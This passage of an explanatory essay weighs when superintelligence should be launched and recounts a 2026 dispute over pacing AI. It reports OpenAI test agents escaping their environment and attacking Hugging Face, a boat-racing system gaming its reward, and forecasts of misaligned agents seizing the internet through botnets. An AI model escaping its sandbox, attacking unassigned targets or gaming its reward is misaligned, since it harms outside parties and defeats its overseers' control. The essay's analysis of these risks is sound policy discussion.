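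He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

### Future generations

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. He says so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in the comments on the paper he wrote that he would not defend this as the correct way to decide. In 2003 he argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction.

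Counting future people changes how long it makes sense to wait before launching AI. Deaths from old age during a delay are terrible for those who die, but they do not end humanity, so only other existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic, are reasons not to wait. Suppose these risks amount to 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if people waited about 29 years, until the risk from AI was below 1 percent. In Bostrom's basic model, they would launch after eight months, with the risk still above 18 percent.

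In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concluded from a similar model that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that people who cared only about their own survival should gamble more. Better safety techniques might therefore not make the world safer, because they could encourage such people to launch AGI sooner.

Jones found an exception if AI doubles lifespans. Every later generation would also live longer, so someone who cares about the distant future has more to gain as well as more to lose. In a simple case with no discounting, that person would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. But this again compares having AI now with never having it. Someone who counts thousands of future generations would lose little by waiting 29 years for a much safer version.

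### Consent

A company that launched a superintelligence would decide for 8.2 billion people, unlike a heart patient, who decides whether to have an operation and bears the risk alone. The statistician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's argument for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, and by Bostrom's arithmetic, a man of that age has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

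Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks this strengthens the case for speed if society prioritizes the worst off. Yet many old people care more about their grandchildren than about living for centuries, and nobody has asked the poor whether they would accept the risk.

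The objection that people have not consented to AI's risks also applies to delay, because those who would die during a pause have not agreed to it either. The lack of consent therefore doesn't determine which choice is right, but it is a reason to leave the decision to governments that voters can remove. In American polls, far more people have wanted to slow AI down than to speed it up.

### Unknown probabilities and the difficulty of proof

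Surgeons know roughly how dangerous a bypass operation is because they have performed it many times. The models depend on that kind of record, but nobody has one for superintelligence. With logarithmic utility, the period of use that Jones's model justifies falls from 40 years to zero when the yearly risk rises from 1 to 2 percent, and no expert can reliably tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one. Taleb's argument about ruin also applies to the 40 years, because a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about one chance in three over that period.

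Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, tries to explain why better evidence is so hard to get. Michael Nielsen, a scientist, wrote a well-known introduction to neural networks and later doubted whether he should have worked on AI. He worries that science will uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He knows of none so far, but he points out that the atomic bomb also seemed impossible to competent people, including an American admiral and explosives expert who said it would never go off.

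Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how a superintelligence could kill everyone. Nielsen gives three reasons why they are unlikely to get a convincing one:

- If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence.
- If the argument were strong enough, people would act on it and prevent the disaster.
- Anyone who worked out a practical route would be wise not to publish it.

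These reasons explain why the lack of a detailed account is weak evidence of safety, but they aren't evidence of danger. Someone with a groundless fear could give the same excuses. The point about people acting on strong arguments is also too hopeful, since governments had good warnings about lead and asbestos for decades and did little.

Sceptics can still ask for tests on existing models, which don't require anyone to publish instructions for a disaster. Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention to whether AI will escape human control. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous if a doomsday cult owned it, so he would rather ask how much power a system gives to whoever directs it.

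### A risk that people can change

In Jones's model, using AI carries the same risk every year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, which safeguards they build and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. People should therefore ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

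Under Jones's equations, with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, people should not use the AI. If safety work cut the risk to 0.1 percent a year, they should use it for about 27 years and become 14 times as rich, with a total risk of under 3 percent. An optimist who wants the benefits of AI therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety research.

Bostrom's model already lets the risk fall over time, but at a set rate whatever anyone does. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He gives no figure, and he runs a company that sells AI, so his confidence needs independent support. One careful developer also cannot control what the others do. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he now wants to slow development and has outlined legislation to do so.

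Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change which technologies people build first. A month after Andreessen's manifesto, he published the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that delay does great harm, and pointed out that even the world wars hardly interrupted the long rise in life expectancy. But he denied that markets would choose the right technologies by themselves. The air in rich cities became cleaner and the ozone layer began to recover because people decided to repair the damage.

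In *d/acc*, a sequel to the essay, Buterin (2025) calls his proposal defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, virus-removing air filters, and secure software. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, the original essay won praise from people who wanted to speed up AI and people who feared it. Nielsen liked it because Buterin does not try to explain everything with one idea.

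The proposal avoids part of the trade-off in Jones's model, since a better air filter saves lives without adding to the risk of extinction. The proposal is harder to apply to AI itself, because the same skill can serve both sides. Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws for defenders, but attackers could use that skill too. Buterin's examples of successful repair also involve slow damage, which people could see and survive while they worked on a remedy, but a hostile superintelligence might not give them time.

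In case legal liability for harm proves too weak, Buterin suggests preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. This resembles Bostrom's pause near the end, except that it would cover every developer at once. Manufacturers would have to build the controls into AI chips in advance, and governments would have to agree on who could use those controls.

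## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI down

In 2023 most of the people who wanted to slow AI down worked outside the companies building it. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the month the letter appeared.

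In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement did not commit them to any action, and their companies kept building larger models. By September 2026 all three wanted the industry to slow down, and the president of the United States was calling their fears a hoax.

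### Clark's optimism and the charge of fear-mongering

A speech that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave in Berkeley in October 2025 helps explain the reversal. He published it in *Import AI 431* as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark, 2025). Clark calls people technology pessimists if they think artificial general intelligence is impossible, and technology optimists if they expect someone to build it, perhaps soon. His optimism is mainly a belief about how powerful machines will become, whereas Deutsch's is a belief that people can solve their problems. People who share Clark's belief have more to fear than people who expect AI to stall.

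Clark described an experiment that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Researchers had trained an AI system to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The system steered the boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it could collect more points that way than by finishing the race. Clark thinks language models have the same basic problem, since developers still cannot specify exactly what they want. He added that newer models showed more signs of recognising what they were and had begun to write parts of the software used to train their successors.

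Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that this time they are real creatures, not a pile of clothes. Anyone who believes the creature isn't real, he said, is guaranteed to lose. In making this comparison, he assumed what he needed to show and left out the harm a false alarm could do. But his practical request was modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about lost jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

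David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides disagreed about the technology. Sacks, who favoured speed, expected less from AI than Clark, who urged caution. Sacks saw gradual improvement and healthy competition, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself.

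### From July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

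A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324 by 2 August, with Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

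Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that they wanted the tools first because a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and each needs a way to verify that the others are slowing down too.

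In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. In posts on X that drew more than 125 million views, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

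Coxon thought many OpenAI employees had not grasped the stakes, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

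On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and three rivals quickly backed him. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) quotes Altman as agreeing that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Musk as writing "Dario is right", and Hassabis as calling the essay the "right path forward". Musk wanted competitors to examine one another's models before release, while Hassabis wanted a standards body for the whole industry.

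### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind partly because of the start of recursive self-improvement, one of two developments he named. He thought it had made AI advance much faster since about that summer, and feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The evidence for such a speed-up was real but incomplete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. AI makes it easy to write long programs, so that figure could rise without matching progress. In a more informative experiment, described in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to propose and test ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved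 performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. The test was small, with only two people and one problem, and the article acknowledges that such results do not show when AI research will be fully automated.

The other development was the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei argued that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast assumes that attackers' abilities will grow faster than either alignment or defences. The attack is evidence that the misalignment exists, but a single incident cannot show how fast abilities, alignment or defences are changing.

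Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He had wondered what researchers would do with the extra time, since that year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models offered "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's case for pausing only near the end also relies on the idea that extra time is more useful once researchers have more capable models to study.

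This answers only part of the case for the 2023 pause. The letter calling for it also sought time for developers to agree on safety standards and for governments to set up regulators, and neither task requires experiments on an advanced model. Three years later, the employees' letter was still asking for tools to verify a slowdown, which governments could have started developing in 2023.

The essay proposes three steps:

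1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, Amodei asked the government for a waiver.
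3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Altman adopted the proposal for evaluators but did not want to wait for the rest. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could begin without a new law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI.

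### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. On 14 September he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His main argument was about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that rushing to regulate would lose the race, and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

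The argument about a race doesn't depend on the danger being a hoax, and the two claims are in some tension. If AI is powerful enough to let its owner dominate the world, the owner should also worry about an AI that nobody controls. Trump could consistently believe that AI will be both powerful and obedient, but he would need evidence that it will be obedient, and the recent behavior of OpenAI's agents was some evidence against that.

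Sacks replied more carefully, conceding that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories. He said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should "go ahead" and slow down, but they should stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic. A company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could owe enormous sums in compensation, he argued, so it had a selfish reason to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also thought that companies already have incentives to make their models safe.

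Sacks was right that some precautions need nobody's permission, as OpenAI had shown by interrupting its training. Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful, but the reason weakens as the possible harm grows. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. They would have a financial reason to spend up to that much on preventing the accident, a tenth of what prevention would be worth to everyone. Liability could not be enforced at all if the accident killed everyone.

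Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, has described the risks as overblown. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Trump telephoned Huang on 14 September during an interview at a technology conference and assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over. The previous week, Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Even if someone had organised the publicity, the warnings could still be true.

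Chinese state media also opposed the essay, but for the opposite reason to Trump, who thought a slowdown would help China catch up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Communist Party-owned newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Each reaction fits one part of the plan, because Amodei wanted American companies to slow down and wanted tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

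### When a race makes sense

A simple game shows how the value of winning and the fear of disaster affect two countries' choices. Suppose the winner of a race to powerful AI gains 10 units and the loser gains nothing. If both countries pause, each gets 5 units with no risk of disaster. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 20 percent chance. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but hurrying raises the chance of disaster to 30 percent. If there is a disaster, neither country gets the prize and each loses *C* units.

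If its rival pauses, a country can expect 5 from pausing and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*C* from racing, so pausing is better when *C* is above 15. If its rival races, the country can expect −0.2*C* from pausing and 0.7 × 5 − 0.3*C* from racing, so pausing is better only when *C* is above 35.

| Cost of a disaster to each country | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
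| Below 15 | Race | Race |
| 15 to 35 | Pause | Race |
| Above 35 | Pause | Pause |

Below 15, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each races, although both would be better off if both paused. Between 15 and 35, each is willing to pause if it can be sure the other will too, so verification could decide the outcome. If all the benefits are twice as large, both thresholds double. Someone who believes the winner of the AI race will gain everything will therefore think it sensible to race even when the risk of disaster is high.

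The countries may also judge the danger differently. If the leader rates the harm from a disaster at 40 and the laggard rates it at 10, the leader pauses and the laggard overtakes it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites a more elaborate model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which giving the laggard fewer chips does not end this situation and only its taking the danger more seriously does. The article criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

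In the simple game, though, fewer chips could help. If the laggard puts the loss at 10 and gets nothing when it fails, racing against a paused leader is worthwhile only if the laggard's chance of winning, given no disaster, is above 87.5 percent. Tighter chip controls could push that chance below the threshold. They might also convince the laggard that the leader wants to win rather than prevent a disaster, which would make an agreement harder.

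Verification is the weak point of any treaty. Amodei compared a possible limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests allowed underground tests because governments could not reliably detect them from a distance. An agreement on AI might have to begin with things inspectors can count, such as chips, and leave research methods for later.

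### Critics who want more than pacing

David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, is among those who find pacing too weak. Developers who move more slowly may still build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Some people who share this worry want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the cap. Coxon also thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, though he was hopeful that the American companies could agree among themselves.

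Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects to Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for rivals to copy. The company calls this a "race to the top" on safety and argues that it works best if Anthropic leads the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that by staying ahead, Anthropic also makes others hurry towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Liron Shapira, another commentator on AI safety, made a harsher version of this argument in 2025. He believed Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried, but thought that by building AI anyway they made it seem acceptable for everyone.

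The political scientist Dave Karpf wanted the companies to have less say in the matter. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, but the evaluators Anthropic invited in had no such power. They could still usefully tell the public what they found, though a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become embarrassing.

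### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a one-page accord on safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment
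- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to whom the others report

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Nothing in the accord slows development. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying on the same day that there would be one winner and probably no second place.

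Still, the accord changed what the two sides disagreed about. Huang and Zuckerberg signed a document that treats misaligned models as something to monitor, and Trump accepted the outside evaluators included in Amodei's first step. The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone should be able to enforce the safeguards, and whether companies should slow down while building them.

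### Speed limits and how to measure speed

In November Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still opposed a pause but wanted developers to take the time to build AI more carefully.

Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If a company needs four months to build each generation, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months and cut the number of generations a year from 3 to about 1.7. If AI shortened the work to one month, the same wait would cut the number from 12 to about 3. The rule would therefore slow a company most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when Amodei is most worried.

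It would also give companies a reason to divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would count as "much stronger". Lawmakers would have to define the phrase, which would require a way to measure capability. Other versions of pacing also require one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability.

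According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity, an idea that came from Pachocki, as the measure for the limits.

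Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. If the model gives a probability of one in ten to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 10. If it gives one in five, its perplexity is 5. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to each piece. The measure is useful because anyone with access to a model can calculate it from a fixed set of texts, without having to argue about which tasks count as intelligent.

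Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company could keep its model's text prediction at the permitted level and use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at research or hacking. Clark's boat learned to drive in circles through reinforcement learning, so the limit might encourage the kind of training in which models learn to pursue the wrong goal.

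Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model's abilities compare with people's. In 2022, even modest language models already predicted text better than people did, though they were much worse than people at most kinds of work. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, because a company would find it harder to manipulate a perplexity score, secret tests and a count of its chips all at once.

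### What motives can and cannot tell

Each side accuses the other of speaking for profit, and both have a point. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) sets out the charge that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit the leader. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had not postponed the sale. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause had come days after the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

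In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which offers one answer to Trump's question about industries that ask to be regulated. Suppose safety audits cost every AI developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $200 million. The large company might welcome the audits because they would hurt its small competitors more.

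Amodei's supporters had interests too. Musk rents data centres to Anthropic. Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, but he gave up little by doing so. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had recently named 2027 as the earliest likely date.

Rapid AI development is also profitable. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips when companies race, and share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Trump had tied his reputation to the boom in data centres and the stock market. If a financial interest were enough to refute the warnings, it would also refute Huang's reassurance.

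A warning is weaker evidence when its source has something to gain from giving it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious. A company that profits from warnings would issue one 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 percent of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate from 10 to about 14 percent. A witness with nothing to gain would also warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious, but only 10 percent of the time if it were not, so that warning should raise the estimate from 10 to 50 percent.

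The same reasoning applies to dismissals. If someone who profits from speed would dismiss the danger 90 percent of the time when it was not serious and 60 percent of the time when it was, their dismissal should lower the estimated chance of serious danger from 10 to about 7 percent. A suspect motive does not make the opposite claim more likely in either case.

Coxon is closer to a disinterested witness. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and his warning did not help Anthropic's reputation for safety. But the leading companies employ thousands of people, and some of them would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. His resignation is therefore better evidence that people inside the companies are sincerely afraid than that they are right. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is more specific, and it is unlikely to have been meant as publicity.

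The charge of regulatory capture is easier to judge from the proposed rules than from anyone's character. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for protection from lawsuits and for a federal law that overrode stricter state ones. In November Amodei opposed any weakening of liability and wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which counts against the charge. His request for an antitrust waiver supports it, because companies allowed to agree on a slower pace could use that permission to restrict competition. A waiver that covered only safety and let officials attend the meetings would reduce that danger.

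### Claims that outsiders can check

Many of the claims in the dispute can be tested without trusting the companies or the White House, although some tests need access that outsiders do not yet have.

| Claim | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack | The victims' records, and the investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group |
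| AI is speeding up AI research | Embedded evaluators compare the same research tasks with and without AI |
| Agents could soon take over the internet | Independent tests of new models on simulated networks with active defenders |
| Extra time makes models safer | Researchers fix their tests for misaligned behaviour before a slowdown and repeat them afterwards |
| A slowdown would let China win | Regular comparisons of Chinese and American models, and counts of advanced chips |

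The investigation established that the attack on Hugging Face happened, but people can still disagree about its cause. The agents' behavior may have shown a deep alignment problem, or OpenAI may simply have been careless with its tests. Better isolation should end such incidents if carelessness was the main cause. If models in well-isolated tests keep attacking targets that nobody gave them, alignment is the problem.

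Amodei's forecast also has a date, between March and September 2027, which is 6 to 12 months after his essay. He was predicting what a group of agents could do without adequate safeguards, so he would not be refuted if no such incident had occurred by the end of that period. But if independent tests then showed that the best models still could not spread through ordinary, defended networks, he would have been wrong about the timing. If the tests showed that they could, the people who called the danger a hoax would have to explain why nobody would lose control of the models.
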